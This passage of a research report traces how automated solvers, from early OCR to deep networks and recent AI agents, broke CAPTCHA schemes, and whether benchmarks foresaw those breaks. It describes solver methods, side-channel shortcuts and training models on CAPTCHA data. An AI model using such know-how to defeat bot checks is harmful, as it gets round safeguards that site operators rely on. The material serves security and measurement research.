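The researchers then simulated an operator responding to the attack by altering the pictures in ways people would hardly notice but that mislead the classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to zero. The general model's fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%, so it could still supply labels. After retraining on about 1,800 altered pictures, roughly 200 puzzles' worth, the classifier recovered to 57%. Over 12 simulated monthly rounds of new alterations, it recovered each time, reaching about 62% on average.

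The simulated operator knew about the classifier but not about the general model used to train it. An operator who altered the images to target both might do better, but the simulation did not cover that case. The method also did not extend to reCAPTCHA challenges that divide a single picture into squares, because the general model located objects too imprecisely to train the classifier.

### What a redesign buys

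The table lists what each approach needed to break a new scheme. The success rates show what each approach achieved with those resources at the time, but they come from different tests, so they don't measure how much better one solver was than another.

| Year | Solver | Labelled examples | Other work for a new scheme | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Chellapilla and Simard | 2,500 | A hand-written segmentation routine | 5–66% |
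| 2011 | Decaptcha | 500 for training | Choosing and adjusting routines | 0–93% of attempts |
| 2014 | Bursztein and colleagues | Well under 1,000 | Correcting some misread letters | 5–55% |
| 2016 | Gao and colleagues | 500 | Very little | 5–77% |
| 2017 | George | Five clean images per character (reCAPTCHA) | Not given | 57–67% |
| 2018 | Ye and colleagues | 500 | Describing the style; over two days of computing | 3–92% |
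| 2024 | Ousat and colleagues | None | None | About 20% at the first attempt |
| 2025 | GPT-5 in *COGNITION* | None | An instruction | 61% on average |
| 2026 | Salman and Bicakci | None by hand | None, or brief retraining | 88% of live puzzles |

If an operator changes the design every *R* days and an attacker needs *T* days to adapt, the solver works for a fraction 1 − *T*/*R* of the time. Yahoo's 2004 replacement for EZ-Gimpy lasted about four months before researchers reported a solver. If attackers always took that long, an operator who changed the design twice a year would block the solver two thirds of the time. If they took three days, the same schedule would block it less than 2% of the time, and the operator would need a new design every four or five days to get back to two thirds.

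This calculation assumes that the solver does as well on the new design as on the old, and often it did not. Ye and colleagues got 3% on Google's test because the imitation did not reproduce the fonts. Small changes could also lower a generic solver's success rate. When Gao and colleagues moved the letters in Baidu's challenges one pixel closer together, their solver's success rate fell from 44.2% to 21.2%, and at three pixels to 8.4%. But crowding also makes the challenges harder for people. Bursztein and colleagues found in 2014 that when letters overlapped enough to bring their program's success rate close to zero, the rate for human readers was below 20%.

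Designing a scheme also takes less work than it used to. Thomas and colleagues built a generator that could produce text challenges of any difficulty, and tested 10,000 of them on people and on their solver. People and the solver failed together under most distortions, but removing strips of ink from the letters stopped the solver while people could still read them. In *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2020) used the technique behind their attack to design a countermeasure that greatly reduced the attack's success. Scripts like Liu and colleagues' can generate unlimited interactive puzzles.

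An attacker who imitates the script that generates a puzzle also gets unlimited training data, so new families of puzzle are more useful than new puzzles from an old family. *COGNITION*'s redesigned animal puzzle, for example, stopped several leading models, though not all. But the operator has to check that people of different ages, on different devices, can solve puzzles from a new family, and an attacker with a general model needs no equivalent test.

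Even a good new family of CAPTCHAs every week could raise attackers' costs only so far. If a redesign makes software more expensive than labour, attackers can go back to paying people, who also adapt quickly, as they did to Asirra. A redesign can therefore raise the cost of a pass by at most the difference between the price of a human answer and the cost of a software one, and only until the software catches up.

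## The lifespans compared, and whether breaks were sudden

By the 1% standard, most of the schemes described so far lasted between four months and two and a half years before someone published a break. Programs took much longer to match people. They did so on two very different tests, text reCAPTCHA and Asirra, within two months of each other.

### Dates for eleven schemes

| Scheme | Deployed | First published break | Success rate at that break | First reported abuse | Retired |
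|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista filter | 1997 to 2000 | December 2002 | 0.2% | unknown | unknown |
| EZ-Gimpy | September 2001 | November 2002 | over 80% | spring 2002, method unclear | August 2004 |
| Hotmail, letters and arcs | 2002 | April 2008 | 61% (estimate) | July 2007 or early 2008, method unclear | unknown |
| Yahoo, second version | August 2004 | December 2004 | 45.7% | unknown | unknown |
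| Asirra | March 2007 | March 2008 | 10.3% | about January 2010, by paid workers | October 2014 |
| reCAPTCHA, text | mid-2007 | December 2009 | 18% | unknown | March 2018 |
| reCAPTCHA, first audio test | 2007 or 2008 | 2008 | 58% | unknown | by May 2012 |
| Yahoo, crowded letters | March 2008 | 2008 | 26% (estimate) | unknown | unknown |
| reCAPTCHA v2 grid | December 2014 | March 2016 | 70.8% | unknown | still in use |
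| reCAPTCHA, spoken phrases | 2017 or 2018 | December 2018 | about 90% | unknown | unknown |
| hCaptcha grid | by April 2020 | 2021 | 95.9% | unknown | still in use |

The abuse column has only three dates, and it isn't certain that any of them refers to software. Better evidence comes from internet forums. Motoyama and colleagues paid $540 for Xrumer, a program that posts spam on forums, and confirmed that its October 2008 version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of four major forum packages. The makers of two of them, phpBB and vBulletin, soon released new versions that defeated Xrumer. By 2010 it could solve the standard CAPTCHA of only one major package.

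*Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021) covers a much larger set of schemes, charting 77 by year of creation and year of break. It found that researchers had broken most of them within a few years. By its dates, EZ-Gimpy lasted about three years, from its invention in 2000 to a 2003 paper, but it lasted 14 months if counted from Yahoo's launch of the test to the first news report. The success rates in *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* also need careful reading. The 78% given for Megaupload's test is the share of challenges in which a program separated the letters, and the only rate listed for Asirra is the 10.3% from 2008.

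### Lifespans in months

The next table counts months from deployment. "Not reached" means that no published solver described here reached that level on that version.

| Scheme | 0.01% standard | 1% standard | Parity with people | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista filter | 24–71 | not reached | not reached | unknown |
| EZ-Gimpy | 0 | 14 | no human rate to compare | 35 |
| Hotmail, letters and arcs | 64–75 | 64–75 | not reached | unknown |
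| Yahoo, second version | 4 | 4 | not reached | unknown |
| Asirra | 0 | 12 | 83 | 91 |
| reCAPTCHA, text | 30 | 30 | 78 | 129 |
| reCAPTCHA, first audio test | 18 or less | 18 or less | not reached | 59 or less |
| Yahoo, crowded letters | 9 or less | 9 or less | not reached | unknown |
| reCAPTCHA v2 grid | 0 | 15, or 0 by guessing | 15 or more | 144 so far |
| reCAPTCHA, spoken phrases | 6–24 | 6–24 | probably the same | unknown |
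| hCaptcha grid | 0 | 12 or more, or 0 by guessing | 12 or more | 80 or more so far |

The zeros come from blind guessing. If Google graded answers to the v2 grid as leniently at launch as it did in 2016, picking three pictures at random would have passed about 6.5% of challenges from the first day.

Parity is hard to date because it depends on which people the programs are compared with. The program that Sivakorn and colleagues published in 2016 already beat the workers at one solving service on the v2 grid. A better program from 2020 only narrowly beat the paid participants in a later study and did worse than university students. Programs probably reached parity on EZ-Gimpy by 2004, when one solved 99% of challenges.

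Delays in publication also affect the shorter lifespans. The developers of the Hotmail attack kept it confidential for more than half a year. They found the flaws in Yahoo's crowded letters within a week of the test's release.

### Whether lifespans shortened

The available dates don't show that later schemes lasted less or more time than earlier ones, even though programs were improving. Five schemes have reasonably exact dates for both deployment and a solver that met the 1% standard. In order of deployment, they lasted 14, 4, 12, 30 and 15 months. The later scheme lasted longer in seven of the ten possible pairs, but a random ordering would produce at least seven such pairs about a quarter of the time.

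The dates are inexact and don't help much in comparing lifespans. Microsoft revised the Hotmail test several times after 2002, so the version that researchers broke may have been much newer than the test's exceptionally long lifespan suggests. Researchers also chose which tests to attack, so the dates partly reflect when they took an interest.

The lifespans to parity seem more regular, at 83 months for Asirra and 78 for text reCAPTCHA, but the two cases are hardly independent. Both tests appeared in 2007, and deep convolutional networks brought both to parity in the winter of 2013–14. The date a new method arrives can therefore matter more than the age of the test. A picture or text test launched in 2012 would probably have reached parity at about the same time, after less than two years.

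### Why steady progress can look sudden

If a program gets each of *n* items right with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, it passes a challenge with probability *r*^*n*, as with Asirra's photographs. A 1% relative increase in *r* then raises the success rate by about *n*%.

| Accuracy on one item | 4 items | 8 items | 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
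| 70% | 24% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% |

Suppose a program is attacking an eight-letter test, and its accuracy on single letters rises by five percentage points a year. It meets the 0.01% standard when it reads 32% of letters correctly, and the 1% standard about five years later, at 56%. It needs another seven years to solve half the challenges, but then less than a year and a half to solve 90%. Someone who noticed the program only in those last months would think the test had failed suddenly, although by the 1% standard it had been broken for years.

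The 2017 attack on Google's spoken digits shows the same effect without any passage of time. Combining six speech services, instead of using only the best one, raised accuracy per digit from roughly two thirds to 93% and the attack's success rate from about 10% to 85%.

The formula does not cover a step that every item depends on. If a program can't find the letters in a crowded word, getting better at reading single letters doesn't help. A new method that solves that step can raise the success rate from almost nothing to a high level at once.

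### How suddenly text reCAPTCHA fell

Text reCAPTCHA is the best candidate for a sudden break of this kind. In October 2011 Bursztein and colleagues reported that Decaptcha solved none of it, and 26 months later Google's network read 99.8% of the hardest reCAPTCHA words.

Decaptcha's other results also suggest that text schemes tended to break all at once or not at all. Bursztein and colleagues wrote that they either clearly broke a scheme or failed, and never had a success rate of around 0.5%. As few as 100 labelled challenges were enough to show whether Decaptcha would break a scheme. This holds only for the challenges that Decaptcha answered rather than skipped, since it solved just 0.6% of all Skyrock's challenges.

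Decaptcha's score of zero is also weak evidence of what other programs could do. A program had solved 18% of the challenges in use in December 2009. In the same year as Decaptcha, *The Robustness of Google CAPTCHAs* (El Ahmad, Yan and Tayara, 2011) reported an attack on both reCAPTCHA and Google's own test. Reddy and Cheng cite another program that solved 31.75% of reCAPTCHA's visual challenges. Some solvers therefore fell between the two extremes, though they faced different versions of the test.

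Even so, multiplying letter accuracies doesn't fully explain the increase. If the words had eight letters, an 18% success rate means reading 81% of letters correctly, and a 99.8% rate means reading 99.97% correctly. The error rate per letter therefore fell from about one in five to one in 4,000, a factor of more than 700.

Part of this leap came from resources that few attackers had. Gao and colleagues tested their 2016 program on the old reCAPTCHA that had defeated Decaptcha, and it solved 7.8%. They noted that they had trained it on only 500 samples, whereas Google had used millions and powerful distributed computing. In 2014 another program trained on a small sample had solved 22.7%. For attackers without Google's data and computers, the test was still weakening gradually after Google's researchers had fully broken it.

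The December 2013 paper also made a longer project look like a single event. Google had begun work on a replacement for distorted text about half a year earlier, after finding that computers could read it almost perfectly. The change was fast, but it took place over many months and out of public view.

Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the web page for their 2011 paper, *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, that generalised solving techniques have made its attacks and design advice obsolete.

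### Gradual progress on photographs and speech

Asirra's photographs stayed much the same, so its record shows progress more clearly. The designers assumed an accuracy of 60% on a single photograph, and the three measurements since then were 82.7% in 2008, 92.9% in 2012 and 98.9% in 2014.

The Asirra results mostly support a gradual decline. The 2012 program solved 41% of challenges, about halfway between the 10% of 2008 and the 88% of 2014. But the error rate on single photographs fell unevenly, from 17.3% to 7.1% in about four years and then to 1.1% in less than two. At the earlier pace, the second improvement would have taken about eight years. Deep learning therefore brought parity sooner, although Asirra had already failed the 1% standard.

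The results for audio CAPTCHAs are harder to interpret because each comes from a different test. The best general speech recognisers had a success rate of about 1% in 2009, 10% in 2017 and 90% in 2018.

Published success rates for programs built to break reCAPTCHA's audio test also rose and fell, from 58% in 2008 to 1.5% in 2011, 99% in 2012 and 52% in 2013, as both the programs and the recordings changed. Breaking the test took little new work by 2021. According to ITPro's *Researcher breaks Google CAPTCHA using speech-to-text AI*, a researcher named Tschacher reached 97% by modifying the published code of the 2017 program.

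### Breaks that needed no advance in AI

Some schemes failed because of mistakes in their design. The free service Captchaservice.org, for example, warped its letters differently each time, but a given letter almost always kept the same number of dark pixels, so a program could identify most letters by counting them. Gao and colleagues date the first attack on the service's schemes to 2006, and a later version of the attack solved nearly every challenge.

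Guerar and colleagues call such methods side-channel attacks, because they avoid the AI problem the test is supposed to rely on. They describe one against Minteye, which asked visitors to find the undistorted version of a swirled picture. Swirling lengthens the edges in a picture, so the program chose the version with the shortest edges, without having to recognise what the picture showed.

A design flaw can exist from the first day and go unnoticed for years, so the date of the break depends mainly on when someone looks. Once someone finds it, the success rate can jump from zero to nearly 100%. The operator can often fix the flaw without making the test harder for people, which is seldom possible when programs have become better at reading or seeing.

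Many breaks combined a flaw with ordinary progress in AI. EZ-Gimpy had a short word list, Hotmail's challenges always had eight characters, the width of Yahoo's crowded text revealed the number of letters, and Google at first marked the v2 grid leniently. At least four of the eleven first breaks in the table depended partly on a flaw. The breaks of Asirra and text reCAPTCHA, the two clearest cases of parity, depended far more on better AI.

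### Why schemes outlived their breaks

Yahoo kept using EZ-Gimpy for 21 months after the first published break. Asirra stayed in service for 79 months after its first published break, and text reCAPTCHA for 99 months. Google's v2 grid is still in use almost 11 years after researchers first broke it.

Individual versions often disappeared much sooner. Within six weeks, Google replaced the text that the 2009 program could read, and it replaced one of its audio tests hours before the release of a program that solved it. The Register reported in November 2011 that Digg had already dropped the test that Decaptcha had broken. Motoyama and colleagues knew of well-run sites that kept a spare CAPTCHA ready, and explained that a change in the overall success rate over several days can alert an operator to a software solver. Operators could evidently replace a CAPTCHA quickly, so the long survival of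 some schemes needs another explanation.

Broken CAPTCHAs stayed in use partly because good substitutes were lacking. Yahoo's replacement for EZ-Gimpy was broken within four months, and harder tests drive visitors away. *Exploring User Interaction with Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, 2024) describes a study in which 174 of 574 paid participants gave up before solving the ten CAPTCHAs assigned to them. Participants who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to give up as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. But text reCAPTCHA stayed in service for more than three years after Google introduced v2, mainly because many websites had not switched. Searles also found distorted-text CAPTCHAs on 14 of 200 leading websites, years after generic solvers had appeared. Those sites had alternatives, so inertia is a more likely reason than a lack of substitutes.

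A broken test can still protect sites of little value to attackers, as Asirra did for small wikis. This depends on few other sites using the same test. The forums that Xrumer attacked were often no more valuable than those wikis, but thousands of them shared the same few CAPTCHAs, so one solver could get past the tests on all of them.

Google's other defences are the best-supported explanation for why it can keep using a broken grid. By its own figures, Google saw no significant change in abuse when it made its CAPTCHA text easier to read in 2013. Outside tests also suggest that it relies on more than the puzzle. *Aura-CAPTCHA* cites a finding that cookies and browsing history matter more than the challenge on reCAPTCHA v2. Other defences would not explain why Yahoo kept EZ-Gimpy while its managers could see account abuse increasing.

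## Whether the breaks could be seen coming in public benchmarks

On the day operators deployed them, a reader of published AI results could have predicted that several schemes, including Google's picture grid, would be broken. But benchmarks, the public test sets researchers use to compare programs, were poor guides to how soon a scheme would be broken and which schemes would last longest.

A fair test of whether a break could have been predicted uses only results published before the CAPTCHA was deployed. The forecaster picks the benchmark whose task is most like the CAPTCHA's and finds the best accuracy on a single item. Raising that accuracy to the power of the number of items in a challenge gives a predicted success rate, which the forecaster can compare with the rate that counts as a break. The rule is crude, but it can be applied without knowing whether the CAPTCHA was later broken.

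### Benchmarks and breaks by date

| Scheme | Deployed | Related benchmark result | Date of result | Later break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, second version | August 2004 | 0.4% error on handwritten digits | 2003 | 45.7%, December 2004 |
| Asirra | March 2007 | A deep network wins the ImageNet contest | autumn 2012 | 88%, February 2014 |
| reCAPTCHA, text | mid-2007 | 96% of Street View house numbers read | December 2013 | 99.8%, December 2013 |
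| reCAPTCHA v2 grid | December 2014 | A deep network wins the ImageNet contest | autumn 2012 | 70.8%, March 2016 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, street scenes | by 2019 | Yearly contests in object detection | from 2005 | 83%, 2020 |
| reCAPTCHA, spoken phrases | 2017 or 2018 | Software matches human transcribers on phone calls | October 2016 | about 90%, December 2018 |

In four of the six rows, the benchmark result came before the CAPTCHA scheme appeared. The exceptions, Asirra and text reCAPTCHA, both appeared in 2007, before deep networks transformed image recognition.

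The handwritten digits come from MNIST, a collection with one digit in each image. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* gives 0.4% as the lowest known error rate, achieved by the network that Chellapilla and colleagues used against six commercial text schemes. At that error rate, a program would pass a five-character challenge 98% of the time. The forecast that Yahoo's new test would be broken was correct, though the actual success rate was less than half the predicted rate.

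The same rule predicts 97% for Google's test, but the network succeeded on only 4.9%. The network misread letters in the six schemes 10 to 44 times as often as handwritten digits. More importantly, MNIST shows one digit at a time, so it can't measure segmentation, the step that made Google's test much harder than the others. A forecaster who relied on MNIST would have expected all six schemes to be about equally weak.

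Results on house numbers had the same limitation. Earlier in 2013, the best programs read single digits from the Street View collection with about 97.5% accuracy, but someone had already cut those digits out of the photographs. The first network to read whole numbers so well appeared in the same paper as the reCAPTCHA result, so it gave outsiders no warning.

The signs appeared earlier in ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest that began in 2010 with 1,461,406 photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. PASCAL VOC, an older contest, had 19,737 photographs of 20 kinds that year. Each ImageNet program could offer five labels per photograph. In 2012 the winning deep network's labels left out the right one about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. That year's event also included a smaller contest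 to tell apart 120 breeds of dog.

For Asirra, this gave about 16 months' warning that programs would match people. It came too late to predict the first break, because Golle's program had already passed the 1% threshold in 2008 with much simpler methods.

Google's picture grid is the clearest case of a break that people could have foreseen. It launched two years after the 2012 contest, when Russakovsky and colleagues had already begun comparing the best programs with people. A program could recognise wine or buses without solving the many hard, open problems in image recognition that, as Hossen and Hei explain, made image CAPTCHAs seem safer than text. Google's later street scenes used only 19 kinds of object in the sample that Hossen and colleagues collected. Anyone could already train a detector on COCO, a public collection released in 2014 with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 kinds.

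Speech recognition benchmarks were a misleading guide to the security of Google's audio CAPTCHAs when they used digits, but a good one when they used phrases. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 5.9% of words on recorded telephone conversations, about the same as that of professional transcribers. In 2017 no single speech service could reliably solve Google's spoken digits, because isolated digits over noise give a recogniser little context. After Google switched to phrases, a single service was enough to solve them.

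### The detector that could hardly find a cat

The most misleading benchmark result came from PASCAL VOC and concerned cats and dogs, the two animals in Asirra. Programs in this contest had to find objects in ordinary photographs and draw boxes around them. Parkhi and colleagues report that in 2011 a leading detector, the deformable part model, had an average precision of only 31.7% on cats and 22.1% on dogs. It reached 54% on bicycles, which keep a fixed shape. The next year, the same kind of model sorted 92.9% of Asirra's photographs correctly.

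The detector's 31.7% is its average precision. To calculate this, the organisers rank a program's boxes by its confidence and work out what share are correct at each point down the list. Missed animals, boxes in the wrong place and false alarms in photographs without animals all lower the score. Tossing a coin gets 50% on Asirra but scores close to nothing on PASCAL VOC. Reading 31.7% as accuracy on one photograph would therefore be a mistake, and would give the detector about a one-in-a-million chance of sorting all twelve.

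Asirra also removed most of the difficulty, because every photograph contained a cat or a dog and the program only had to decide which. Parkhi and colleagues made the task even easier by looking for faces instead of whole bodies.

Their own collection of pet photographs was a much better guide. The face detectors scored 94.2% on it, which implies passing 49% of Asirra challenges, while their score on Asirra's photographs implies 41%. Both figures appeared in the same paper, so the first gave no advance warning either. The comparison does suggest that a benchmark has to share the CAPTCHA's task, not just its subject. In 2011 the most informative figure about Asirra was still Golle's 82.7%, from three years earlier.

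### The designers' forecasts

In September 2001, researchers at Berkeley and the Palo Alto Research Center presented PessimalPrint, a test that shows a word as it might look in a very bad photocopy. The journal version, *PessimalPrint* (Baird, Coates and Fateman, 2003), predicted that the test would "defy automated attack for many years", because optical character recognition had improved slowly over the previous decades.

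The evidence came from a small experiment, described by Baird and Popat, in which ten graduate students helped find a range of image damage at which people could always read the words and three commercial OCR programs never could. But PessimalPrint drew on only 70 words, so a blind guess would succeed 1.4% of the time. That is above the 1% standard, so the forecast was wrong from the beginning, even if OCR never improved.

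The broader claim, that the gap between people and machines was "only slowly narrowing", held for about three years. By the end of 2004, programs had solved EZ-Gimpy, Gimpy-r and five other text tests. The designers had extrapolated from commercial software built for clean documents, but attackers could train a program on the damaged letters.

Published evidence already suggested that this might work. In 1997 a group that included Jabri, at the University of Sydney, compared people with a neural network at reading heavily degraded documents. The network used the context of a word as efficiently as people did and was only slightly worse at recognising characters. That study is a better benchmark for PessimalPrint than the commercial programs were, and unlike their results, it suggested that a machine might be able to read such degraded text.

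Baird and Popat did anticipate where attacks might come from. They noted that research on document images had so far ignored adversaries, and asked whether machines could use a word list better than people could, and how easily a program could reverse the damage to an image. Mori and Malik soon suggested an answer to the first question by using the word list against EZ-Gimpy. The Gimpy-r attack suggested an answer to the second by stretching the letters back into shape. Baird and Popat also thought it premature to assume that machines would find objects in natural scenes harder than degraded text. This held up well, since programs matched people on reCAPTCHA's words and Asirra's animals within two months of each other.

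Elson and colleagues, who designed Asirra, expected programs to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Such a proviso makes a forecast hard to refute, because anyone can call a successful attack a major advance. It doesn't excuse this forecast, because Golle attacked Asirra with standard tools and published five months after the designers' conference paper. The forecast's weak point was its assumption that a program would be 60% accurate, which seems to have come from the informal poll of vision experts. The designers could have tested this by training an ordinary classifier on a few thousand of their three million photographs, as Golle did.

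The Microsoft group's 2005 forecasts were more accurate. Chellapilla and colleagues expected the gap between what people could solve and what programs could solve to narrow. By 2014, Bursztein and colleagues had found that when letters overlapped enough to stop their program, human accuracy fell below 20%.

Their second forecast, that segmentation would be the basis of stronger tests, held for about eight years. The best crowded text lasted until the Google network of 2013, although the arcs in Hotmail's test failed much sooner, in 2007. Chellapilla and colleagues had also outlined the kind of attack that eventually succeeded, in which a recogniser looks for letters everywhere in the image. In their trials the recogniser found one to four false letters for every real one, which by their count left between 12,870 and 10.5 million ways to choose eight letters. They said a recogniser that found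 fewer false letters would do far better.

They were wrong to expect that simply changing the typeface, the distortion or the arcs would force an attacker to do extensive work. They had reason to doubt this, because they had broken Yahoo's second test with practically the same routine they used on Ticketmaster's.

Malik, who was trying to break these tests, made a more accurate forecast than most of their designers. In April 2002 he expected to defeat EZ-Gimpy fairly easily, and by September his student's program could. He had the advantage of knowing what his own methods could do, which no one could learn from a benchmark at the time.

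### How much hindsight is in the table

The pairings above look convincing partly because they were chosen after the breaks. A forecaster in 2007 would not have known which benchmark to consult about Asirra. One candidate was Caltech 101, a collection from 2004 that researchers commonly used with 15 to 30 training pictures for each of 101 kinds of object. An attacker on Asirra only had to tell cats from dogs and could label thousands of pictures of each, so a low score on Caltech 101 would have been a poor guide to whether the attack would work. The Oxford pet collection, which matched Asirra's task, did not exist until 2012.

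Matching benchmark results to CAPTCHA breaks in hindsight also hides false alarms. In 2003, the record error rate of 0.4% on MNIST suggested that programs would soon read any text CAPTCHA almost perfectly, but they took ten years to do so on reCAPTCHA.

A forecaster could have done nearly as well without any benchmark. At least eight of the eleven schemes compared in this report were broken by the 1% standard within three years, so "broken within three years" would usually have been a correct prediction. Benchmarks are most useful for predicting when programs will match people, which happened years later and depended on general advances in AI. ImageNet in 2012 was useful here, though six pairings are too few to show how often such a signal is right.

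The warning from benchmarks also came late because an attacker needs only low accuracy. A program that can already find the letters has to read only 56% of them correctly to pass 1% of eight-letter challenges. That 44% error rate is 110 times the MNIST record. People tend to notice a benchmark when programs approach a perfect score, but a forecaster should have watched for the much lower accuracy at which a whole challenge becomes worth attempting.

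### Attacks that no benchmark measured

Some attackers avoided the task that the benchmark measures. Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez (2009) found in *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* that some measurable properties of Asirra's image files helped separate cats from dogs. Their attack needed no advance in image recognition, and they concluded that the designers' safety margin was quite optimistic. The same approach worked on HumanAuth, another test that asks visitors to sort pictures, and they found no easy way to secure either scheme.

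Guerar and colleagues describe similar attacks on other designs. One group got past the most popular slider puzzles by using the JPEG image format to measure how continuous a picture was, without recognising any object or shape. In CAPTCHaStar, the visitor moves scattered points until they form a figure. Its attackers looked for the moment when the points were most concentrated.

A flaw can also come from the choice of pictures. Avatar CAPTCHAs ask visitors to separate human faces from computer-generated ones, and their designers had tested them only against random guessing. *Solving avatar captchas automatically* reports that ordinary recognition methods solved the test as often as people did. The paper attributes this mainly to biases in the two sets of faces and does not fault the idea itself.

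Because of such shortcuts, a scheme could be unsafe even when programs scored poorly on the benchmark. A good score was better evidence that a scheme was unsafe, since a program that can do the whole task needs no shortcut.

### Benchmarks made of CAPTCHAs

In 2003 Baird and Luk asked colleagues for ways to include CAPTCHAs in research competitions, so that people would attack new designs systematically. The Kaggle contest did this for Asirra a decade later, and since 2025 several groups have tested general AI models on CAPTCHAs. Testing on CAPTCHAs themselves removes the need to guess which other task is similar enough to predict a break.

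The new benchmarks are good at showing which kinds of puzzle are weakest. In June, *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten families of puzzle, using clean web pages and standard settings. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on average, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Text was the easiest family, and several models transcribed it perfectly or almost perfectly. Even the leading model made mistakes when it had to click icons in a given order. No model had solved that type of puzzle in May 2025, and GPT-5 solved it only 10% of the time that December. A reader of the 2025 results could therefore have predicted fairly well which puzzles would last longest.

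It is harder to predict from benchmark scores when a puzzle will be broken, because the scores go out of date quickly. In May 2026, *CaptchaMind* still cited the 40% success rate from a year earlier as evidence that the puzzles were very difficult for the strongest agents. Three months before that paper, Liu and colleagues had reported success rates of 80% to 100% on some of the same types. An operator who chose a puzzle based on the older figure could have deployed it after it was broken.

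Tests of general models also underestimate what an attacker can do by training a model on CAPTCHAs. In March 2026, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* reported the effect of training an open model, Qwen3-VL, on examples of reasoning about CAPTCHAs and acting on them.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, before CAPTCHA training | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.9% |
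| Qwen3-VL, after CAPTCHA training | 84.2% |

Training eliminated almost three quarters of the open model's failures and took it from well behind the two commercial models to well ahead of them. The trained models also needed fewer steps per solved puzzle, which makes them less likely to run out of time. A forecaster who looked only at the untrained model would have missed most of what an attacker could do with it.

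Some benchmarks now also include training data. *CaptchaMind* comes with 16,000 generated puzzles in eight categories, labelled with the relevant regions and the steps to a solution. *CaptchaArena* (September 2026) is a large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. These datasets help designers find weaknesses earlier, but they also save attackers the work of making their own examples.

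Liu and colleagues made the latest forecast of this kind when they called the gap between people and agents on their 27 new families of puzzle "persistent". They say a robust defence must keep programs' success rate close to zero, and the best agent they tested scored 5.9%. But they tested general models with no training on these puzzles, much as PessimalPrint had tested commercial OCR programs with no training on damaged words.
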